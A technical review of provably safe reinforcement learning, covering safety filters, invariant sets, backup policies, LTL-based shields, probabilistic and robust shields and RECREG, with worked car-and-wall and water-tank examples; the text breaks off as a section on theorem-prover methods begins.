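# Formally verified safe reinforcement learning: safety backups and state-wise constraints

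## What it means for a learning agent to be provably safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing how much reward follows. It has produced strong game players and capable robot controllers, but an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and on a physical machine some random actions wreck the machine or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning covers the methods that address this problem, most of which make accidents rarer without ruling them out. Provably safe reinforcement learning is the stricter branch, in which a mathematical proof shows that the agent will never violate a stated safety condition, in training or in use, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of this branch, started from 620 papers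 and counted 47 that belong to it.

Most of these methods let the agent take any action that leaves it with a known way to stay safe afterward, such as braking to a halt. A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes any that would leave the agent without such a fallback. Showing that the agent learns its task well requires a separate proof, and a method can do well on safety but badly on learning, or the reverse.

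### The learning problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). For a car driving towards a wall, the state could be its distance from the wall and its speed, an action could be an acceleration held for one second, and the reward could grow with the distance travelled. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Anything that matters for safety therefore has to be part of the state. For example, if worn brakes stop the car later than new ones, the state has to include brake wear.

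A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The agent usually does not know P, so it must learn from experience.

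Q-learning is the textbook way to do so. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the correct values if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Trying every action in every state takes computing time in a simulator, but with a real car it includes driving at the wall from every distance and at every speed.

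### Safe on average and safe at every step

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time it crashes. The agent then weighs crashes against progress, and nobody knows in advance how many crashes will occur under a given penalty. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written penalty can miss details, so an agent can score well while behaving unsafely.

The constrained MDP separates safety from the reward by adding a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a budget d. It has become the most popular formulation, and existing algorithms are easy to adapt to it because the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected return. But the constraint limits only the average cost. A budget of 0.01 crashes per episode (one run from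 start to finish) permits about 100 crashes in 10,000 episodes. Discounting can weaken the constraint further. Many formulations discount the cost as they do the reward, and at γ = 0.99 a crash at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the total, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step would satisfy a budget of 0.01.

Many hazards call for a state-wise constraint, a condition that must hold at every time step of every run, rather than a condition on an average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Whether it may let go now does not depend on how often it has obeyed this rule before. The paper defines a state-wise constrained MDP, in which the cost of every transition in every run must stay below its limit.

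Applying a constraint at every time step does not by itself guarantee safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, one of which bounds the *expected* cost at each step. A policy can satisfy that bound and still crash in some runs, as long as crashes are rare enough at each step. The strict version requires the cost to stay below its limit with probability 1 at each step.

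In theory, the two models are equivalent when the budget is exactly zero, because costs cannot be negative, so if their expected sum is zero, the probability of any cost is zero too. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the strict problem as a limiting case of the constrained MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes another encoding, which sends every violation to a heavily penalized failure state that the agent can never leave. Neither formulation helps much with learning, because an agent that estimates the cost of crashing from samples needs samples that include crashes. This is the main reason researchers so often enforce strict constraints with an external filter.

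Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. Zhao and colleagues separate methods whose final policy is safe from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms the same way and find that the two classes correspond to different types of constraint. Algorithms that bound a cumulative cost usually aim for safety after convergence, while those that impose a strict limit at each step typically cover training too. Safety after convergence may be enough for a policy trained entirely in simulation, but a policy that learns on the road must also be safe during training.

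### States from which failure is already certain

A safety proof requires an exact definition of the failure set, the states that the system must never reach. Oh and colleagues define it with a margin function g(s) that is negative in those states and no others. For the car, g can be the distance between the bumper and the wall, so stopping with the bumper just touching the wall (g = 0) still counts as safe.

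People choose the failure set, and sometimes they narrow it on purpose. No controller can stop another driver from ramming a parked car. Krasowski and colleagues report that practitioners therefore often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which accidents that other parties make inevitable do not count as violations.

A rule that only requires the agent to be outside the failure set now is too weak. A car 5 m from a wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s has not crashed, and its margin is positive, but it needs at least 10 m to stop if its brakes slow it by at most 5 m/s². The crash became unavoidable a little earlier, through an action that broke no rule when the driver took it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies this as the basic problem of safety-critical control.

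The remedy is to find an invariant safe set, meaning a set of non-failure states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set. The largest such set is the viability kernel. From speed v the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, so its viability kernel consists of all states whose distance d is at least v²/10. Full braking keeps the car in this set because each metre travelled shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre, leaving the spare distance d − v²/10 unchanged. No larger set would work, since nothing stops the car sooner than full braking.

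For each state in the set, the safe action set contains the actions after which every possible next state is also in the set. A next state is possible if it has a nonzero probability under the model. The safety backup is a fallback action or policy that keeps the system safe from a given state. For the car, the backup is full braking.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy by two conditions. First, there must be a terminal set of safe states that the policy never leaves once it is there, such as the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. Second, from the states around that set, the policy must reach it within a fixed time without entering a failure state. The states from which the policy can do this form the recoverable set, which is itself an invariant safe set. A designer who has a backup policy therefore also has an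 invariant set, without needing to write down its boundary.

The backup limits the size of the recoverable set. If a gentle backup brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a car with 15 m to stop falls outside the set even though hard braking would easily save it. The time limit also matters. With a limit of two seconds, even full braking can stop the car only from 10 m/s or less, so a filter built on that backup would forbid 12 m/s on an empty road. Kim and colleagues note that the filter can also be overcautious because it tests whether the backup manoeuvre would work, and so may intervene when continuing the agent's own plan would have been safe.

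"Backup" also has a second, unrelated meaning in the literature. Textbooks call the Q-learning correction a backup because it carries the value of s′ back to s. A "safety Bellman backup" is the same kind of rule, but it computes a state's safety from the safety of its successors. "Safety Bellman update" is a clearer name because it reserves "backup" for the manoeuvre.

### The induction argument

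With these definitions, the central proof is short. Suppose the system starts in an invariant safe set and the agent takes only actions from the safe action set. The first state is in the set by assumption. If the state at some step is in the set, the agent has at least one safe action to take, and every outcome of a safe action lies in the set, so the next state is in the set too. By induction, every state of the run is in the set. The set contains no failure states, so the run never reaches one.

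Krasowski and colleagues treat this argument as the basis of all the methods in their survey. It is useful for learning because the proof does not depend on the reward, the learning algorithm or the quality of the policy. It holds for a random policy at the start of training and for a badly trained one a year later, since safety depends only on which actions reach the machine.

Oh and colleagues also prove the converse result that no fixed policy can avoid failure with certainty from a state outside the viability kernel. They argue by contradiction. If a policy did stay safe forever from such a state, the states from which it does so would form an invariant safe set. Adding them to the kernel would produce a larger invariant safe set, but the kernel is by definition the largest. A filter that keeps the system inside the viability kernel therefore rules out no behaviour compatible with safety.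 A filter that uses a smaller set rules out some, which may reduce performance.

The difficulty lies in meeting the assumptions that the system starts in a good state and that someone has found the safe set. For a car and a wall, one formula gives the set. For a general system with several continuous variables, the classical method divides the state space into a grid and computes the safety of each cell. Oh and colleagues put its limit at about six dimensions, where a grid with 100 points per dimension already has 10¹² cells. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the grid by training a backup policy, and reports results on tasks with up to ten state dimensions. The robot car in Oh and colleagues' experiments has 40 or 72 observation dimensions, depending on the task.

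### A car in front of a wall

The car is 20 m from the wall and approaching it at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the agent picks a new action once a second. To judge an action, the filter calculates where the car will be after one second and the distance it would then need to stop.

| Action for one second | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from there | Total | With 20 m available |
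|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 10 m | safe |
| Coast | 10 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | safe, nothing to spare |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 25.4 m | rejected |

Accelerating would not cause a crash within that second, but it would leave the car 9 m from the wall with no way to avoid hitting it. A test that checks only for collisions would accept this state. The filter rejects the action because the state is outside the invariant set.

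The filter allows the agent to coast, but one second later the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and full braking is the only safe action left. If the agent then proposes anything else, the filter has to overrule it.

The example also shows how much the safety guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the engineers can guarantee only that full braking delivers between 4 and 5 m/s². The filter must then assume 4 m/s². Braking at once needs at most 12.5 m, which is safe, but coasting first could need 22.5 m, so the filter must reject it. If the engineers had written 5 into the model and the real brakes delivered 4.9, the proof would still be correct, but a car that coasted first would hit the wall. The proof applies to the real car only if the model is conformant, meaning that the behaviour it predicts includes everything the car can do.

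### Three ways to intervene

A filter needs a rule for what happens when the agent proposes an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish action replacement, action projection and action masking. With the car at 20 m and 10 m/s, a short calculation gives safe accelerations from −5 to 0 m/s², so a proposal of +2 m/s² would be unsafe.

Action replacement discards the proposed action and substitutes a safe one that need not resemble it. The substitute can come from a failsafe controller, which would brake at 5 m/s², or be drawn at random from the safe actions. Using a failsafe controller is more practical because the filter only has to check one proposal and keep one fallback ready. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when time is short or the scene is complicated.

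Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Here that is an acceleration of 0, so the car coasts. The filter finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. The method needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which exists for accelerations but may not exist for separate choices such as "change lane" and "turn back".

Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. This is simple for a finite list of actions. If the policy gives probability 0.2 to braking, 0.3 to coasting and 0.5 to accelerating, and accelerating is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the other two to 0.4 and 0.6. In Q-learning, the maximum in the update also runs over safe actions only. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of actions linearly into a safe range, provided the two ranges have the same centre.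 For the car, the full range from −5 to 2 has its centre at −1.5, and the largest safe range with that centre runs from −3 to 0, so the agent loses its hardest braking. If the car coasts for one second, −5 becomes the only safe action and no safe range with that centre exists.

The choice of rule affects what the agent experiences. If a policy picks accelerations uniformly between −5 and 2, two sevenths of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes all of them to 0, the action that leaves the car on the boundary of the invariant set. Failsafe replacement turns them into emergency stops, and random replacement spreads them over the safe range. The agent can treat the filter as part of its environment and learn in the resulting "filtered MDP". A separate literature studies whether the usual convergence results still hold there.

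Krasowski and colleagues tested all three rules on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor with five learning algorithms. None of the provably safe versions violated the constraints. Replacement, the simplest rule, gave the best average performance, and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened helped further. Two control benchmarks are limited evidence for a general ranking, and the survey restricts its conclusion to these applications.

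### Grades of guarantee

Authors use "safe" and even "guaranteed" for claims of very different strength. A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs in any run that satisfies the assumptions. Such a proof requires the uncertainty to be bounded. If the model allows gusts of any size with some small probability, as a bell curve does, no finite stopping distance covers them all. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally not possible in such cases.

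The next weaker guarantee holds with high probability. A chance constraint requires the system to stay out of the failure set for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, so a guarantee in expectation that allows at most 0.01 undiscounted violations per episode also caps the chance of any violation at 1%. A 1% cap on the chance of violation does not limit the expected number to 0.01, because a policy that spends 50 steps in a forbidden zone in one episode out of a hundred has a 1% chance of violation but 0.5 expected violations.

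Small risks also accumulate over episodes. If each episode has an independent 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 episodes is 63%.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of a high-probability guarantee. Its method adjusts the policy in small updates, each of which keeps the policy close to satisfying a constraint such as "collide in at most a fraction δ of episodes". The paper proves that over K updates the violation of that constraint stays below a tolerance with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed per update. A particular training run may therefore fall outside the guarantee, and even when the guarantee holds, the resulting policy may still collide in a fraction δ of its episodes.

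The proof also gives a sufficient number of episodes for each update, which grows with the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. For 100,000 parameters, a tolerance setting of 0.01, δ̄ = 0.001 and gradient samples no larger than 1 in each component, the formula gives about 40 billion episodes per update. Quite possibly far fewer would be enough, but 40 billion is too many to run in practice. Mestres and colleagues did test policies trained with a practical version of the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that those experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

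Any of these guarantees may also have a finite horizon. The proposition in Krasowski and colleagues' survey covers a run only up to the end of the episode, and the last state only has to lie outside the failure set, even if no safe action is available from there. If the car's episode ended after one second, accelerating would count as safe, because the car would finish 9 m from the wall. This does no harm in a simulator that resets itself, but on a road the car would crash after the guarantee ended. Methods avoid the problem by requiring the run to end in a set of states where the system can safely remain forever, such as standing still.

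Proofs also differ in how they are checked. The induction argument is a proof on paper, which readers check themselves. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a theorem prover verifies every inference, which excludes gaps that a human reader might miss. In model checking, another automated technique, a program examines every state of a finite model. Of the 21 general-purpose methods that Krasowski and colleagues tabulate, three rely on theorem proving and two on model checking. Most of the others compute reachable sets of states or solve control problems numerically, so relying on them means trusting both a paper proof and the code. A machine-checked proof is still about a model, so if the model contains the wrong braking figure, the theorem prover will certify the wrong stopping distance.

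None of these grades requires the agent to complete its task. A car that brakes immediately and stays stopped satisfies every state-wise constraint in the example. Progress needs separate conditions, and control engineers have long treated it that way. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) starts with a filter that already enforces the constraints and adds separate requirements to make the vehicle settle onto its reference path.

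## Shields computed from a finite model and a temporal-logic specification

A formula gave the invariant safe set for the car and the wall. When a model has finitely many states, a program can find the set by searching all of them. It can also handle rules that involve time, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this technique into reinforcement learning from reactive synthesis, the field that constructs controllers automatically from logical specifications. A shield is a safety filter computed this way from a safety rule and a finite model of the environment.

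### From a rule to a game

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. It tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

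Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules exactly. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic, including G for "at every step from now on" and X for "at the next step". The tank's rule has four parts:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The third part means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. LTL can also express goals such as "the tank will eventually be full", but no finite run can violate such a goal, because the tank could still fill later. Shields of this kind enforce only safety specifications, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps.

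A program translates the rule into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. The automaton's state records how recently the valve moved, because the level alone does not determine whether the valve may close. Adding the automaton's state to the system's state turns the timing rule into an ordinary failure set.

A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the tank's level can change. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, and with the valve closed it falls by 0 to 1. The abstraction has no probabilities or energy costs, and it can be much coarser than the real system as long as it is conformant.

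Running the two automata side by side gives a safety game. The controller sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent picks any change in level that the abstraction permits. The controller wins if the play never reaches the error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the opponent does, so it is the viability kernel of the combined model.

### Solving the water-tank game by hand

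Acceptable levels run from 1 to 99 in whole litres. The valve is open or closed, and it must keep its setting for another 0, 1 or 2 seconds, so there are 2 × 3 × 99 = 594 states. The algorithm starts with all of them and deletes any state in which no permitted setting keeps every possible next state inside the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes.

The first round deletes levels 98 and 99 when the valve is open and must stay open, because another second could add 2 litres. It also deletes level 1 when the valve is closed and must stay closed. The second round deletes states that could lead to the ones just deleted. These are levels 96 and 97 when the valve must stay open for two more seconds, since they could become 98 and 99 with a second still to run, and level 2 when the valve must stay closed for two more seconds. A third round deletes nothing, so the game is solved after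 deleting nine states.

| Valve | Winning levels if free to switch | One more second to wait | Two more seconds to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1–99 | 1–97 | 1–95 |
| Closed | 1–99 | 2–99 | 3–99 |

The shield's limits follow from the table. Opening the valve adds up to 2 litres in the first second and leaves two seconds to wait, so the level afterwards must be at most 95 litres. The shield therefore allows opening only at 93 litres or below. Closing the valve can lower the level by 1 litre and must leave at least 3, so the shield allows it only at 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits for the shield their program computed from a 602-state version of the game.

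At 3 litres, closing the valve does no harm if nobody draws water. The shield blocks it anyway because the abstraction permits three seconds of full outflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such blocking is unavoidable. Whenever the shield forbids an action, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and the run so far, in which that action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does later. This "minimal interference" is relative to the abstraction. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, a shield built for one litre per second will still intervene more often than necessary.

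The safety proof uses the same induction argument, and it holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction predicts. The construction counts a play as won once the environment departs from the abstraction, because the controller only has to succeed in environments that match it. From then on, every action counts as safe. If the tank sprang a leak that the abstraction excludes, the published construction would stop restricting the agent when caution mattered most. An engineer would want to add an alarm or a default action for such departures.

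### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference. The shield then executes the first safe one, or substitutes a safe action if all of them are unsafe.

When the shield overrides an action, the designer can assign the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. In either case, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training. A post-posed shield also works with an already trained policy that has no information about the shield. For an agent that is still learning, standard convergence results still apply if it observes the shield's state and the replacement rule stays fixed, because the learning problem is then an ordinary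 MDP.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In a 9×9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A 15×9 world added a moving opponent. The shields took 2 and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively. Only unshielded agents received negative rewards. In the larger world, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for overrides found the best route. Krasowski and colleagues found that such penalties helped on their control benchmarks, so whether they help seems to depend on the task.

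The second setting was a car driving around a block in a 480×480-pixel world. The shield's only input was on which side the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, yet the shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out and may not surface without a diver while it has plenty of oxygen. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and left the score about the same. It read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen images. In the water tank, agents reached an optimal policy with or without the shield, but sooner with it.

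These results show that a small abstraction can protect an agent whose learning problem is much larger. The experiments do not test what happens when the abstraction is wrong, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was exact.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield forbids any action that could lead to failure, however improbable the failure. On a slippery floor this may leave the agent almost nothing to do, and sometimes every action carries some risk. Probabilistic shields therefore use a model with transition probabilities and calculate the risk of each action:

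risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from s′. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that builds shields from these numbers. The user describes the environment in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems, and sets a threshold, for example a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library computes all the risks once, before training, and allows actions whose risk is within the threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows those with the lowest risk. It connects to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. Previously, users had to extract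 the shield from a lookup table and write the connection themselves. They still have to supply the model and a function that translates observations into its states, although the library's companion grid worlds generate their models automatically.

A threshold on the risk of each action does not necessarily bound the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) illustrates this with a three-stage model. In each of the first two stages, the agent can proceed safely or take an action with a 10% chance of failure. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. The dangerous action at either stage has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 allows it. An agent that takes it both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With ten such choices before the last stage, the threshold would still allow the dangerous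 action each time, and an agent that always took it would fail with probability 69%. Each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but later checks do not enforce this.

The problem also appeared in their experiments. One benchmark is a power-management task in which a device serves requests before its battery runs out. Although the allowed probability of failure was 1%, a shield that applied a threshold at each step approved every action of a reward-seeking agent, which failed in 47.9% of runs.

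### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues use a five-state counterexample to prove that no shield can do both when the permitted failure probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to a left or a right room, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. Now suppose the agent reaches the left room and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with the safe policy that is fatal only on the left. If the shield allows it, it must block the fatal action on the right to remain safe, and so it interferes with the safe policy that is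 fatal only on the right. The shield cannot determine which policy the agent is following, because each run shows only one room.

A shield therefore has to make assumptions about the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the coin example it allows both fatal actions. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It is always safe, but in the coin example it allows neither action, and in their experiments it allowed about as little as a classical shield.

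"Saturated" shields lie between the two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. In the example, a shield might allow the fatal action with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Every value of p gives a different saturated shield, so someone has to choose among them.

Heck and colleagues use the agent's behaviour to choose which actions a shield permits. An offline shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the actions the agent proposed in each situation. It permits each logged action if the worst policy then allowed would still meet the risk limit. The order matters because permitting a useless action early can use up the risk that a useful one would need. An online shield starts without a log and makes the same kind of updates between episodes.

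Updating the shield within an episode would break the guarantee. Once the agent reached the left or right room, the updated shield would allow the fatal action in that room. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but the agent would die whichever room it reached.

In a slippery corridor with a 20% limit, the classical shield allowed 2% of a reward-seeking agent's choices, while the online shield allowed 94% and stayed within the limit. On the largest benchmark, a drone task with about 87,000 states, the online shield processed about 900 queries per second. On the same task with a 20% limit, the simple threshold rule also happened to stay within the limit, and it allowed 92% of choices, compared with 73% for the online shield. A per-step threshold can work well, but the designer has to check each case. All of these shields assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

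### Robust shields for probabilities learned from samples

If the probabilities are unknown, they can be estimated from data. But if an action has led to no crashes in ten trials, its observed crash frequency is zero, and a shield that uses this frequency as the crash probability will allow the action freely.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. Suppose the model has 50 unknown transition probabilities and the designer accepts a 5% chance that at least one interval is wrong. Each interval may then have a 0.1% chance of being wrong. After 10 trials without a crash, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 53% on the crash probability. The limit falls to 0.76% after 1,000 crash-free trials and 0.04% after 20,000.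 The resulting model is a robust MDP, in which an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

The model is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). It is approximately correct because the intervals have some width, and only probably correct because they might miss the true values. The final guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. In this example, there is at least 95% confidence that the chance of violating the rule is at most p. If the intervals miss the true values, the guarantee does not apply.

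The shield enforces the bound p on failure probability through a violation budget, which starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each assigned budget must be at least the safest policy's failure probability from that state under worst-case transition probabilities, or a proven upper bound on it. The expected budget after the step, also under worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. A failed state always has budget 1, so the probability of having failed is at most the expected budget, which never exceeds p.

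"Sound" means that every policy that obeys the shield is safe in this sense. "Optimal" means that the best return under the shield matches the best return of any safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the budgets give the shield information that Heck and colleagues' shields lack. Before the coin flip, the agent can assign budget 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which commits it even on the branch that the run will not take.

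Exact optimality requires exact values for the lowest achievable risk. If the shield uses an upper bound β instead, the paper bounds the loss by 2Zε/(1 − γ) for rewards between −Z and Z, where ε = e/(e + m), e is the largest error in β, and m is the difference between p and β at the start. With e = 0.001, m = 0.049, Z = 1 and γ = 0.99, the shield reduces the return by at most 4 on a scale from −100 to 100. If the shield runs on an abstraction, optimality (but not soundness) also requires each abstract history to correspond to only one concrete history, and many useful abstractions don't meet this condition. For a learned model, wide intervals add a further loss, which disappears as samples accumulate.

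Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with one based on simple estimates, in media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. At small and moderate sample sizes, the estimate-based shield earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level. The robust shields met the requirement whenever they could be constructed, but with too few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to construct one. Each safety figure comes from 15 evaluation episodes with three random seeds, too few to measure small failure rates precisely.

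The samples came from a simulator, where the program could try every action in every state. Doing the same on a physical machine would mean taking dangerous actions before any shield existed to prevent them. The user also cannot conclude from intervals that an unobserved transition is impossible, and so must either know which transitions exist or assume that every existing transition has at least some known minimum probability.

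Adaptive shields revise their safety model during training. Heck and colleagues describe several, including dynamic shields that learn an approximate automaton alongside the policy, and a method by Bethell and colleagues (2025) that trains a neural network to distinguish safe state-action pairs from unsafe ones. Heck and colleagues suggest combining such methods with their own shields, but the combination would be provably safe only if the learned model came with a guarantee of its accuracy.

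### Learning the task while still learning the risk

A shield that changes during training complicates Q-learning, because the values being learned shift whenever the set of allowed actions does. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives conditions under which Q-learning still converges.

RECREG trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. Both policies use states that include the automaton's memory. The backup policy's learning rule does not discount later violations, so they count as much as early ones. At step t, the shield accepts the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy forever is below a budget ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The budgets must add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the run.

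This repairs the per-step threshold. Any failure after an accepted action has a last accepted action before it, and the chance of a failure whose last accepted action was at step t is at most ε_t. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem also requires the backup policy's initial risk to be below ε. That condition appears slightly too weak. Suppose ε is 10%, with a budget of 5% for each of two steps, and the first step carries an unavoidable 9% risk. The shield can then accept a 4% risk at the second step, for a total of 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 = 12.6%. The bound holds if the sum of the backup policy's initial risk and all the budgets is at most ε, or if the backup policy has no risk.

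The convergence argument treats the two learning problems separately. The backup policy's target depends only on violations, so changes in the task policy do not affect it. As the backup policy's risk estimates converge, the set of allowed actions stops changing. The task policy uses ordinary Q-learning for allowed actions and pushes the value of blocked actions towards 0. Because all rewards are non-negative, a blocked action with value 0 never ranks above an allowed one. Once the set of allowed actions is fixed, each exact update multiplies the error in the Q-values by at most γ, so the values converge to the best achievable with those actions.

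The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, γ below 1, bounded non-negative rewards, suitably shrinking step sizes, and that some finite horizon suffices to detect any action whose risk reaches its budget. Convergence proofs of this type normally need infinitely many updates for every state-action pair, which is hard to reconcile with a shield that blocks some actions. An action whose true risk exactly equals its budget is also a problem, because its estimated risk could keep moving above and below the budget. If the budgets shrink over time, so does the set of allowed actions. The claim is clearest for episodes of fixed length T with ε_t = ε/T.

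This kind of convergence guarantees little about safety early in training. With a known transition model, RECREG can enforce its limit from the start. When it estimates the model, its guarantee requires on the order of (H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ) visits to every state-action pair, where H is the detection horizon, ε′ the error allowed in the risk estimate and δ the accepted chance of a misleading sample. For 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 million visits per pair, ignoring a constant factor. A third version learns the risks directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only asymptotically.

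Goodall and Belardinelli compared the known-model version with ProbShield, an earlier method in which the agent divides a risk budget among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
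| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

Each method has one shortfall, about as large as the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in every task, even though ProbShield has the stronger optimality theorem. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's extra choices, which make the learning problem harder, so the best safe policy can be hard to find even when the shield permits it.

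In *Seaquest*, RECREG used a neural network that learned to predict the game from its images. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes an automaton with 31 states to encode. RECREG scored higher than the competing methods and kept violations rare. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield had prevented all violations in the same game, but it used the simulator's exact state.

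## Control limits proved safe in a theorem prover

The shield for the water tank came from a search through every state, so building one for a car the same way would require dividing its position and speed into cells. A theorem prover works with formulas instead, and can prove a braking rule for every position, speed and braking strength at once, and for every instant between the controller's decisions. Fulton and Platzer used such rules to restrict a learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), and called the method Justified Speculative Control.

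### Hybrid programs

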